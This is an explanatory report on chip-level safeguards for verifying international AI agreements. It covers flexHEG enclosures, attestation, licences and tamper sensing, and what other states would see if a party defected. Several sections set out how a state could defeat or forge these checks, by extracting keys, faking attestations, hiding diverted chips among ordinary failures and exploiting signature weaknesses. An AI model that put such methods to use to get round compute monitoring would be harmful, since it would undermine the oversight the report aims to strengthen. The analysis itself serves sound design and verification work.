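# Open defeat of AI chip safeguards as an early sign that a state is leaving an AI agreement

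## What does it mean to defeat a chip mechanism openly or secretly?

An international agreement to limit AI development would need some way for each state to check what the others do with their computers. Some proposals build this check into AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together in data centres, and engineers could fit each one with a feature that reports on its use or restricts it. Researchers call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms, or chip mechanisms for short.

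A state that joined an AI agreement and later wanted to get rid of the chip mechanisms could break them openly, or break them secretly and try to keep everything looking normal from outside. Breaking them openly would warn the other states, possibly before the defecting state had trained anything forbidden. No such agreement exists yet, so the literature on breaking one relies on designs and models rather than real cases.

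### Why an agreement would start with chips

According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), frontier AI development needs a large number of chips, and very few firms supply them. Nvidia designs most of the chips in use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek, working under US export controls, trained its V3 model on 2,048 weaker chips in 56 days.

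DeepSeek's figure also points to a limit of the approach. The company used about an eighth as many chips as Meta, and the fewer chips a dangerous system needs, the easier it becomes to train one beyond the reach of any agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025) concede part of this in their companion report on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to escape control, but think the most powerful models probably would not.

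Inside one country, a regulator can ask cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to look for forbidden work, but rival states have no intermediary they all trust. An inspector with enough access to check a training run would also learn how the other side builds its models. The best-developed chip mechanism in these reports is meant to replace the inspector with a sealed device.

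### The flexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposal, called flexHEG, as having two main parts. A guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer, sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read the instructions and data that pass in and out. A secure enclosure seals the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor into one tamper-protected housing.

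Suppose an agreement caps the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a single model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip. The processors in a data centre exchange encrypted messages, add up their counts and produce one statement that the model took fewer operations than the cap. They sign it with private keys that never leave the enclosures. Another state can check the signatures without learning the exact count or anything about the model's design.

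An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity, software or activity. Under continuous attestation, the agreement requires these statements at short, fixed intervals, so other parties can notice a missing statement as well as a false one.

The mechanism's security depends on its secret keys. An attacker who extracted one could sign anything they liked, so the enclosure has to make interference visible, costly, or both. Tamper evidence means that physical interference leaves a trace which an inspector or the device itself can detect. Tamper response adds an automatic reaction, which in flexHEG would be to wipe the keys and optionally blow a large number of microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again. The design keeps this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a rival who broke into the processor could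 destroy another country's chips from a distance.

The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, such as blocking any training run above a certain size that lacks particular safety features. The chip's owner, a quorum of states, or some group in between could have the power to write the rules. Petrie and colleagues add a time limit, under which the processor would have to install new firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) every three months, for example, or it would block the chip.

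An operating licence is a signed, time-limited authorisation without which a chip locks or limits itself. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware change might be enough to add licensing to chips already in data centres, with each licence renewed only if auditors see evidence that the chip's recent work followed the rules. They warn that firmware protections do not fully withstand physical attack.

### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

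Aarne and Petrie distinguish two types of comprehensive agreement that could use such hardware. In a verification-based agreement, the chips prove compliance but do not block violations. A state can start a forbidden training run at any time, and the other parties rely on detecting it and responding. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips will not carry out forbidden work, under rules that no single state can change.

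The two types place different requirements on the enclosure. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. A promise about future use needs a tamper response that disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. Otherwise the owner could make the promise today and next year remove the device that enforces it.

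### Covert and overt adversaries

Covert defeat means disabling or bypassing chip mechanisms while the other parties still receive normal-looking signals. Overt defeat means disabling or bypassing them without hiding it from those parties. Petrie and Aarne make this distinction in an appendix on threat models, which describes the adversaries the hardware must withstand in each use.

When chips are used only for verification, the threat model treats states as covert adversaries, which cheat if they can do so undetected, because "overt non-compliance would render verification systems unnecessary". Verification exists to inform the other parties of violations, and a state that violates the agreement openly has already done that. It has no use for forged attestations, so the engineers have no open attack to design against.

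Even covert attacks are formidable when a state carries them out. A company cheating a domestic regulator would have to limit the secret to a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and tamper with no more chips than it could plausibly report as lost. A state could assign hundreds of specialists and might also have helped design the hardware. Petrie and Aarne imagine a government steering the design of the enclosure so that it is vulnerable to one type of laser attack, and they admit that such planted flaws may be very hard to rule out with confidence.

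Aarne and Petrie list three ways a state could compromise devices. It could corrupt the manufacturing process, divert devices to a secret data centre and tamper with them there, or tamper with them in place at a known site. One of their remedies for planted flaws is to have two blocs that distrust each other each build a security processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure that protects the part comparing the outputs.

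None of these defences has to be perfect. Petrie and Aarne require only that circumvention not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, with random inspections and intelligence agencies backing up the hardware. They point to the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made secret violations less worthwhile despite imperfect verification. It is a poor example, because the convention has no standing inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a party to it. If anything, that history shows that a state can secretly violate a treaty for a long time when there is no routine monitoring.

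Petrie and Aarne say that when a chip mechanism enforces limits, the chip's owner may be a covert or an overt adversary. The mechanism blocks forbidden computation whether or not anyone is watching, so even a government that has stopped caring about its reputation has to defeat it.

Such a government can work in the open, so it could put thousands of technical experts on the search for a flaw. A flaw in the device's logic might let them unlock the whole fleet by a method that scales easily. If the weakness were in the physical protection, engineers would have to open and modify the chips one by one, as on a production line. The pace would depend on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. The number of devices matters more here than in most computer security, because a spy who wants data from a chip may need to compromise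 only one, while a state that wants to escape licensing may have to modify thousands or millions.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes building the lock into the chip itself, focuses mainly on hidden projects run by non-state actors and treats a state openly unlocking its own chips as the ambitious case. Under that ordering, a mechanism could be good enough to stop a clandestine private group but still fail against a determined government, the adversary that matters most for a treaty.

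### Leaving without breaking anything

Engineers can use Petrie and Aarne's argument about verification to decide which attacks to prepare for, but it does not show that states in a verification-based agreement would cheat only in secret. Such a state could easily defect openly by stopping its attestations, turning inspectors away and keeping its chips running. It would not need to break any hardware, because the hardware never restricted its use of the chips.

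Open defection and overt defeat are different events, and whether they happen together depends on the type of agreement. If the chips only verify compliance, the other states would see reports stop, and the defector could begin forbidden training the same day. In a ruleset-based agreement, renouncing the treaty does not unlock the chips. Unless the state has enough chips without the mechanisms, it must still defeat them, which takes time that the other states may be able to use.

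Licensing can blur the distinction between verification and enforcement. If each renewal depends on the chip's recent reports, a state that stops reporting keeps its computing power only until the current licences expire. A state that wanted to leave and keep computing would then have to attack the locks, even though the agreement might look on paper as if it provided only for verification. What other parties would observe in each case depends on how the signals are produced and how often chips stop reporting for innocent reasons.

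### Breakout and warning time

The value of an early sign depends on how much time remains after it. The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control. For a uranium programme, it usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that the 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

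In an AI agreement, breakout is a state's move from compliance to building the capability that the agreement forbids. Breakout time runs from the start of that move until the state has the capability. Detection time runs from the same start until the other parties conclude that a breakout is happening. The difference is the warning time:

warning time = breakout time − detection time

If detection comes after the state has the capability, the warning time is zero. The response window is the warning time minus the time needed to organise and carry out a response.

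Suppose a state needs ten months to unlock its chips and train a forbidden model. The other states in the agreement conclude after one month that it has begun, so they have nine months of warning. If their response takes six months to carry out, the response window is three months. If the state had hidden its work until the eighth month, they would have had only two months of warning, and the same response would have come too late.

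The nuclear analogy is weak when it comes to measuring capability. Physicists can estimate how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, but an AI agreement would have to choose its own measure of the forbidden capability, such as a total number of training operations or a score on a test. A breakout time calculated from a bad measure could mislead everyone who relied on it.

### What exists in December 2026

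Today's chip mechanisms are meant for export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions, so officials want to know where the chips end up. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening enforcement.

The main bill is the Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It defines a chip security mechanism broadly, as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Periodic audits at the buyer's site and location checks by electronic ping would both count. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to choose a mechanism that can reliably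 verify whether someone has illegally diverted covered chips, and require it for those that go to or move within foreign countries. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. This objection is sound, and it would apply more strongly to a state than to a smuggler.

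The Chip Security Act was not law in early December. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add three chip-export bills, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which drew on Bloomberg. The main one would ban sales of one class of Nvidia chip to China for at least 18 months and involves no chip mechanism. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text of the defence bill, so it was unclear whether the Chip Security Act would be in it.

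Nvidia has acted before the law required it to. On 30 November, it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

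These measures fall far short of what a treaty would need. They are designed to catch smugglers, who work covertly and have far fewer resources than a government. They support one country's export rules, and the committee's text does not cover chips that stay inside the United States, which a rival state would insist on seeing before it accepted any limit of its own. They establish where a chip is, not what it computes. Aarne and Petrie doubt that security features built for commercial purposes would be strong enough for international verification, because the companies that make them plan for weaker attackers and rush products to market.

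Purpose-built hardware would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they roughly estimate that adding integrated flexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier work. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitted parts or new firmware would be quicker, but retrofitted parts may be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip, and firmware has only the limited physical protection of existing chips.

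## What do other parties see when chips go silent, miss a licence renewal or report tampering?

Other states would receive short signed messages from the chips in a data centre that runs these mechanisms, but they would not be able to look inside it. If a state openly defeated its chip mechanisms, the others would see attestations and requests for new licences stop, and tamper sensors might go off. No state has yet run such a system on a rival's chips, so the sequences described here come from design papers and from commercial chips that already contain some of the parts.

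### How a chip attests

The verifier, the party that checks the chips, might be another state or an international body under an agreement. It sends the chip a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The chip measures its own state, typically by computing a short digital fingerprint of its firmware, and signs the fingerprint and the challenge together with its private key. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key, confirms that the reply contains the right challenge, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware. Because the challenge is new each time, the owner cannot record a good reply and replay it after altering the chip.

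Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can already do a basic version of this. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia fuses a key into each chip at the factory, the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and a protected area of the server's main processor checks the chip's reports. Nvidia designed these features for clouds where many customers share machines, and they do not protect the chip against someone who can take it apart.

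The verifier also needs a trustworthy list of public keys, since a state that could add keys to it could produce valid replies from chips that do not exist. Chip manufacturers normally supply the list. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each state monitoring the production line publish its own copy, so that anyone can compare the copies.

The speed of the reply limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply returns within 10 milliseconds, the device is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers around the world could locate chips this way for less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be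 somewhere else.

A valid attestation shows which chip replied, what firmware it was running and roughly where it was. A verifier that also has a register of chips and owners can count the chips that have stopped replying, see which sites they belong to, and work out when each one stopped to within one reporting interval.

The verifier learns what the chips were computing only if the design adds that information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one addition, a signed certificate that links a finished model to the code and data that produced it. Programmers have already released a limited open-source version. However, a certificate covers only past work, and the verifier has no information about what a chip does after its last report. The verifier also cannot infer a government's intentions from the silence, because either a power cut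 or an order from the head of state can stop the same 10,000 chips.

### How long a silence can go unnoticed

A single attestation describes one moment. Repetition turns a missing one into evidence, and Petrie and Aarne propose that every chip frequently send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any chip that misses its turn. The schedule also sets a limit on how long a chip can be out of action before other states know about it:

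longest delay = reporting interval + (tolerated misses × reporting interval) + time to confirm

The delay is longest when a state acts just after a good report, because the next report is then a full interval away. The verifier raises an alarm only after more misses than it has agreed to tolerate, and it then needs time to rule out a fault. If chips report every hour, the verifier tolerates two misses, and confirmation takes three days, the longest delay is three days and three hours. Reporting every minute would cut less than three hours from that, so once reports are hourly, the verifier gains much more by confirming faster.

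This delay is only part of the detection time defined earlier. If a state spent six months secretly learning how to unlock its chips and then switched off its attestations, the other parties would notice the silence within days, but the breakout would have begun six months earlier.

### What happens when a licence runs out

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a licence check. The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each one controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. A block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues the licences. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which falls by one with every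 operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a chip that has lost power needs a new licence before it can work again. Petrie designs the chip to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown, shielded location. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that legitimate work can continue while engineers repair a broken network connection.

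When a renewal is overdue, the issuer sees that a particular chip has not requested a licence. The chip may have used up its allowance and locked, which makes it useless to everyone. Or the owner may have removed the lock, in which case the chip no longer needs licences and could be training a forbidden model. The record of requests looks the same in both cases.

An older proposal, offline licensing, might reduce this ambiguity. The chip needs no network connection because its owner can carry the licence to it. Ansari describes a version in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance instead of stopping. It could still answer challenges, so the verifier could tell an expired chip from one that had disappeared.

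Aarne and Petrie would have a clock on the device track FlexHEG's three-month limit on firmware. The first versions might last only one month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. When the time ran out, the device would lock or fall back to a restrictive set of basic rules.

A firmware update would give other states different information from a licence. In Petrie's design, the issuer grants each licence in response to a request from one chip, so it builds up a record of which chips have requested one. A firmware update is the same file for every chip. If the approving states publish it for any owner to download, nobody can tell from the downloads which chips have installed it. Other states would notice a missed update only if the chips also attested their firmware version.

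The update scheme has another weakness. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approving states extend the life of an old version, so that one state could not shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign a new one. If a single signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie would require more signatures and have chips attest their version, but they concede that the state could claim the chips running the old firmware had been lost in transit.

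The maximum delay also depends on how the chip measures time. Petrie and Aarne would accept either a secure clock or a counter of the chip's processing cycles. A counter lets the owner save up computing time by leaving chips idle, so the chip has no fixed date by which it needs another licence. They suggest requiring usage reports to deal with this. Without such reports, the delay formula gives a firm maximum only for licences that run on a clock.

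States may not want a rival to decide whether their chips run. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which a small group of the monitored state's own chips approves the licences, while the verifier watches all communication with that group. The verifier would still get the warning because it would see every renewal, but it could not refuse one, so it would have no way to enforce anything.

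### Why tampering usually looks like silence

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to detect someone breaking into a sealed chip. One is to run a fine conductor through the wall of the enclosure and continuously measure its electrical properties, which change if anyone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, or sudden changes in voltage and temperature. A battery keeps them working when the external power is off. Active sensors can respond within about a millisecond by erasing the secret keys and, in stronger designs, destroying part of the chip with a voltage surge.

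A last message from the chip reporting the tampering would also be useful, but it is hard to arrange. The message would need a signature, because otherwise anyone could send a false alarm in the chip's name. Signing it requires the private key, which the intruder may be after and which the device is meant to erase. In one type of enclosure, the key is derived from physical irregularities in the wall, so the device cannot produce it again once somebody has broken the wall. The message would also have to travel over a network that belongs to the state doing the tampering, and that state can unplug the cable before the tampering begins.

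The "all OK" signal avoids this problem because other states can notice the attack without the chip having to do anything afterwards. They know which chip stopped replying, where it last was, and when it last replied, but they cannot tell whether a sensor detected tampering or the chip went silent for another reason, such as being unplugged. An inspector could find out by looking for a broken enclosure or burnt-out circuits, but a state that has openly left an agreement is unlikely to let one in.

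If a signed tamper report got out in time, the verifier would also know when the sensor went off and perhaps which sensor it was, but not who had interfered with the chip or why. Sensors can also react to harmless events. Petrie and Aarne list a low false-alarm rate as a design goal, but nobody has yet measured the rate for AI chips in working data centres.

An enclosure that is only tamper-evident, like a seal, sends no signal, so tampering goes unnoticed until an inspector sees the damage. In the meantime, the chip may continue to attest as normal. The reporting interval in the formula then becomes the time between inspections. If inspections are random, there is no maximum delay for a given chip, because inspectors may never pick it. Aarne and Petrie propose that devices log when they are switched on and off and that owners explain any gaps, which could help inspectors work out when the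 tampering happened.

### Isolated military sites

The slowest signals may come from the sites that worry other states most. Aarne and Petrie imagine military data centres that have no connection to outside networks and release only a minimal signed statement of compliance. A site might, for example, release one statement each week that all its registered chips had followed the rules.

If that statement did not arrive, other states would know which site had gone silent and when it had last reported. They would not know how many chips were involved, and the host government might consider even the total a military secret. The parties would also have to decide what happens when a few chips break. If one broken chip were enough to block the statement, false alarms would be constant. If the rule allowed for 100 missing chips, the state could remove 100 chips without blocking the statement.

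Isolation also rules out the location check. A reply that leaves the building on a storage device takes hours or days, so its travel time puts no useful limit on how far away the chip could be. The random challenge still proves that the chip signed the reply after the verifier issued the challenge.

Getting licences into such a site is easier than getting information out. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, so that licences can enter without secrets leaving by the same route. This would be enough for time-based licences, but not for Petrie's security blocks, which must send out a random number before they can receive a licence. An inbound-only link also doesn't show the issuer whether the chips have used the licences or are still at the site.

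This table applies the delay formula to four schedules. The daily licence and the three-month lifetime come from the design papers, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

| Signal | Reporting interval | Tolerated misses | Time to confirm | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly attestation | 1 hour | 2 | 3 days | 3 days, 3 hours |
| Daily licence | 1 day | 3 | 3 days | 7 days |
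| Weekly statement from an isolated site | 7 days | 1 | 3 days | 17 days |
| Three-month firmware lifetime, with version attested only at renewal | 90 days | 0 | 3 days | 93 days |

### What a secret defector has to forge

A state that defects openly needs only to make its chips run, and it can let the attestations stop.

Erasing the keys does little to deter such a state, because it only stops the chips from attesting, which the state no longer wants them to do. Only disabling the chips themselves would stop the state. Petrie and Aarne consider a milder version of disabling, in which the erased key also unlocks firmware that the chip needs to work. But a state that obtained this firmware once could revive all its chips, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

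A state that defects secretly has to do everything an open defector does and also keep the chips' signals normal. Suppose it alters 10,000 chips that report every hour and wants to hide this for 180 days, which takes about 43 million valid replies. Software could produce the replies automatically if the state had the chips' keys. The obstacle is obtaining 10,000 different keys, each from an enclosure built to erase its key during a break-in. If the state succeeded with 99% of the chips, it would still have to explain why the other 100 had gone silent.

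The state also needs a believable account of what the altered chips have been doing. Baker and colleagues describe checks that use equipment outside the chips, such as power meters. A verifier could add up the work a data centre declares and compare it with the electricity the chips consumed. If the chips were secretly doing something else, the declared work would seem to have taken too long or used too much power. The verifier could also rerun random parts of a declared training run on a trusted computer and see whether the results matched. A forged account would have to pass all these checks and agree with the attestations.

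A secret defector would also have to keep passing the verifier's checks. Petrie and Aarne propose running improved detection software on old logs, so a false account that fooled the verifier in 2030 might fail in 2032. They also point out that an open defector can keep adjusting a forbidden workload until the chip's automatic check accepts it, while a secret defector risks exposure with each failed attempt. The verifier loses this advantage if the state knows how the check works. Petrie and Aarne admit that keeping those details from a government would be difficult, and that some agreements would require publishing them.

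In some designs, a state could easily hide that it had unlocked its chips. Petrie's main security block stores no secret, so attackers have none to extract, but this also means that a renewal request does not prove that a chip sent it. The state could keep submitting random numbers in the chips' names, and the requests would look ordinary to the issuer. Licence renewals are therefore weak evidence of compliance unless the chips also send signed attestations.

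A government could also get around the forgery problem by removing chips from the system. Aarne and Petrie worry that it could report some chips as missing and move them to a secret data centre, and would then need only a plausible story about the loss. If the chips required licences, the issuer could refuse to renew those of the missing chips, which would reassure other states as long as nobody broke the chips' locks.

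Forging statements from many chips is usually hard because the state has to attack the chips one at a time. The most dangerous exception is a flaw shared by every chip, such as a factory backdoor or a weakness in the signature method, which could let the state forge statements for a million chips almost as easily as for one. Other states would then have to rely on inspections and intelligence to discover the deception.

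### How secure the hardware is

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that verification built into AI chips faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". They point to a poor track record. In 2020 a graduate student using a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing. There has been some progress elsewhere. Breaking the startup protections on iPhones was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years.

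AI chips have a particular problem because the same chip does the AI work and reports on it. Better security may make the chip slower or delay its release, and manufacturers have strong commercial reasons to avoid both. Hardware mistakes are usually permanent. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. They think existing features might be secure enough, but they would rather add separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers, so that a single flaw could not cut off all of the verifier's information.

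These criticisms apply most directly to ordinary commercial chips, whereas flexHEG would put the chip in a sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under the US standard for such enclosures. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers have broken an older IBM model. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably get into the best enclosures available today, and they cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost would largely determine whether a state could alter a handful of chips or a whole data centre.

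Ansari is more confident about large numbers of chips, arguing that physically editing thousands one by one would be uneconomic even for a state. That may be true of the most delicate laboratory methods, but the argument does not apply to a cheaper physical method that the state could use on a production line. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacturing the more serious threat from governments. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's security blocks can be as small as planned, because protecting them against eavesdropping on their electrical activity would take up more space.

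Most of the hardware is also immature. Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-step scale and puts attestation based on existing commercial features at "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Attestation that could withstand a state that holds the chips is a step lower and still requires research and development, as do flexHEG's verifiable statements, embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing. On-site inspection is in the top category and could start now.

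Scher and Thiergart reached a similar judgement in November 2024. They wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research, but thought that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari's review, published 17 months later, still placed flexHEG in the research category. Scher and Thiergart's alternative is more physical access, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras. States that signed an agreement soon would probably have to rely on those inspectors for most of their information, and a state's refusal to admit them would be a clearer signal than any the chips could send.

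### What happens if the signatures fail

Attestations, firmware updates and most licence designs rely on digital signatures. A signature is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one or find some other way to forge it. If a state could forge attestations, it could alter its chips and still send normal reports. If it could forge licences, it could keep the chips running without opening their enclosures, so no tamper sensor would go off. Other states would notice a chip that stopped reporting just as easily as before, but they could no longer rely on normal reports as evidence that the other chips were unaltered.

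Petrie warns that quantum computers may be able to break commonly used signature algorithms, including ECDSA, which Petrie's main design uses. Petrie and Aarne add that progress in AI could speed up the development of quantum computers. They recommend post-quantum signatures, which are designed to withstand attacks by such computers.

A government might also know of a weakness and keep it secret, which Petrie includes in the threat model. If one party to an AI agreement suspected that a rival could forge signatures, it would have good reason to distrust any chip mechanism that relied on signatures.

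Switching to post-quantum signatures would be sensible, but new algorithms can fail too. Rainbow, a signature algorithm first proposed in 2005, was a finalist in the US government's search for post-quantum standards when the cryptographer Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022). His attack could recover a private key at Rainbow's lowest security level in about a weekend on an ordinary laptop. In July 2022 the US standards agency, NIST, selected three other signature algorithms.

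An AI chip may stay in service for years after someone breaks its signature algorithm. If the algorithm is in the firmware, the parties may be able to replace it with an update, if they can still trust the update's signature. Ansari notes that if the algorithm is built into the circuits, they have to replace the hardware. Petrie builds the public key into the circuits so that nobody can change it later, and therefore recommends mixing several kinds of security block on each chip, some using post-quantum algorithms and others using no cryptography.

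The blocks without cryptography would share a long list of secret bits with the licence issuer, and each licence would have to contain the bits that the block requested. Every licence reveals part of the list, so Petrie would renew these blocks monthly instead of daily to make the list last longer. If a state learned to forge the daily licences, the monthly blocks could still stop its chips, but the state might get several weeks of computing first.

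## How can defection be told from ordinary chip failure?

AI chips go silent for many innocent reasons. They break, engineers switch them off for maintenance, and whole sites lose power or their network connection. A firmware update can go wrong, a signing key can expire, and the authority that issues operating licences can fail. Other states would need to know how much silence to expect before they could treat it as a sign of defection. Nobody has measured this for chips under an agreement, so the best figures come from companies and universities that run large clusters.

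### Interruptions and dead chips

The best-known figures are from Meta's Llama 3 training run. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips, according to Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware. Hardware caused most of the 419 unplanned interruptions, including 148 from faulty chips, 72 from chip memory, and 35 from network switches and cables.

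Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* calculated an annual failure rate of about 9% from these figures by scaling the 220 interruptions from chips and their memory up to a year and dividing by the number of chips. But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean a chip has died. One failed process can stop a job on thousands of chips, and engineers can often restart it on the same hardware. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 chips, restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures.

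*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's figures from a training job on about 32,000 chips. There were 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, 78% of them attributed to hardware. The 678 interruptions listed include 42 for maintenance, 38 for system reboots and 36 for network faults. A firmware bug also stopped some storage drives from accepting new data. Under an agreement, any of these problems might stop a healthy chip from reporting. Salpekar and colleagues expect an interruption every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, or 80 a day. If each one destroyed a chip, 29% of the chips would be dead within a year.

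University data also show far more errors than permanent chip failures. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer with 1,168 AI chips. They counted 63,253 errors, but fewer than 1% of the chips had the kind of memory fault that probably led to a replacement. Delta's AI servers were available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, a fleet of a million chips would have about 5,000 out of service at any moment. Even a server that only needed a reboot was once unavailable for 23 hours.

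Some healthy chips are idle on purpose. Experienced cloud providers told SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that they keep 2–6% of their servers as spares. In a fleet of a million chips, that would be 20,000 to 60,000 spare chips, so an agreement would have to require spares to stay switched on and keep attesting.

### How many chips die each year

Estimates of the permanent failure rate differ widely, even when they use the same data. The Titan supercomputer ran 18,688 AI chips from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the average life of a Titan chip at 2.8 years and derives a failure rate of about 30% a year. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, points out that more than 95% of the chips in Titan's best-cooled positions survived for three years, which is a failure rate of less than 2% a year.

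The two readings measure different things. *GATE* averages over the whole machine, including many chips that failed early, while Goedecke deliberately leaves out badly cooled chips. A verifier would have to deal with both well-cooled and badly cooled chips. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) reports that Titan's operators had to rework its chips three times, twice for the mechanical assembly and once for the circuit boards. A fleet's failure rate can therefore change sharply partway through its life, so last year's rate may be a poor guide to this year's.

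Recent figures don't settle how often chips fail permanently. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Those rates may include parts other than the chips. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026), Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith say that at more than 10,000 chips, a 0.01% failure rate guarantees a failure every day. If they mean a daily rate, that is about 3.7% a year, though not every failure is permanent.

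### Sudden and gradual losses

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 registered chips and 5% of them fail permanently each year. The other parties would expect 50,000 failures a year, or about 137 a day. If the failures are independent, the daily number would have a standard deviation of about 12 (the square root of 137), so most days would have between 113 and 161 failures.

If 10,000 chips went silent in one day, nobody could mistake it for normal wear, because that number is more than 800 standard deviations above the daily average.

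The state could instead remove the same 10,000 chips gradually, at about 27 a day, and report them as failed. Reported failures would then rise by 20%, from an expected 50,000 a year to 60,000. If the other parties knew that the true failure rate was exactly 5%, they would still catch this quickly, because after a week there would be 192 more reported failures than expected, about six times the normal weekly variation. But they would not know the rate that precisely. If it could be anywhere between 4% and 6%, 60,000 failures would be consistent with honest reporting, and watching for longer would not help.

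Other states could narrow the range of plausible failure rates by comparing the same model of chip across countries or by checking the manufacturer's repair records. They could still disagree about the rate because cooling and workload differ. A quantity of 10,000 chips matters because DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 2,000.

### When many chips fall silent together

A sudden loss of 10,000 chips rules out ordinary wear, but it does not prove that the state has defected. The Delta supercomputer had eight system-wide outages during the study by Cui and colleagues, and none were caused by failed AI chips. Network problems caused three, file system problems caused two, maintenance caused two, and one followed a power fluctuation during a tornado.

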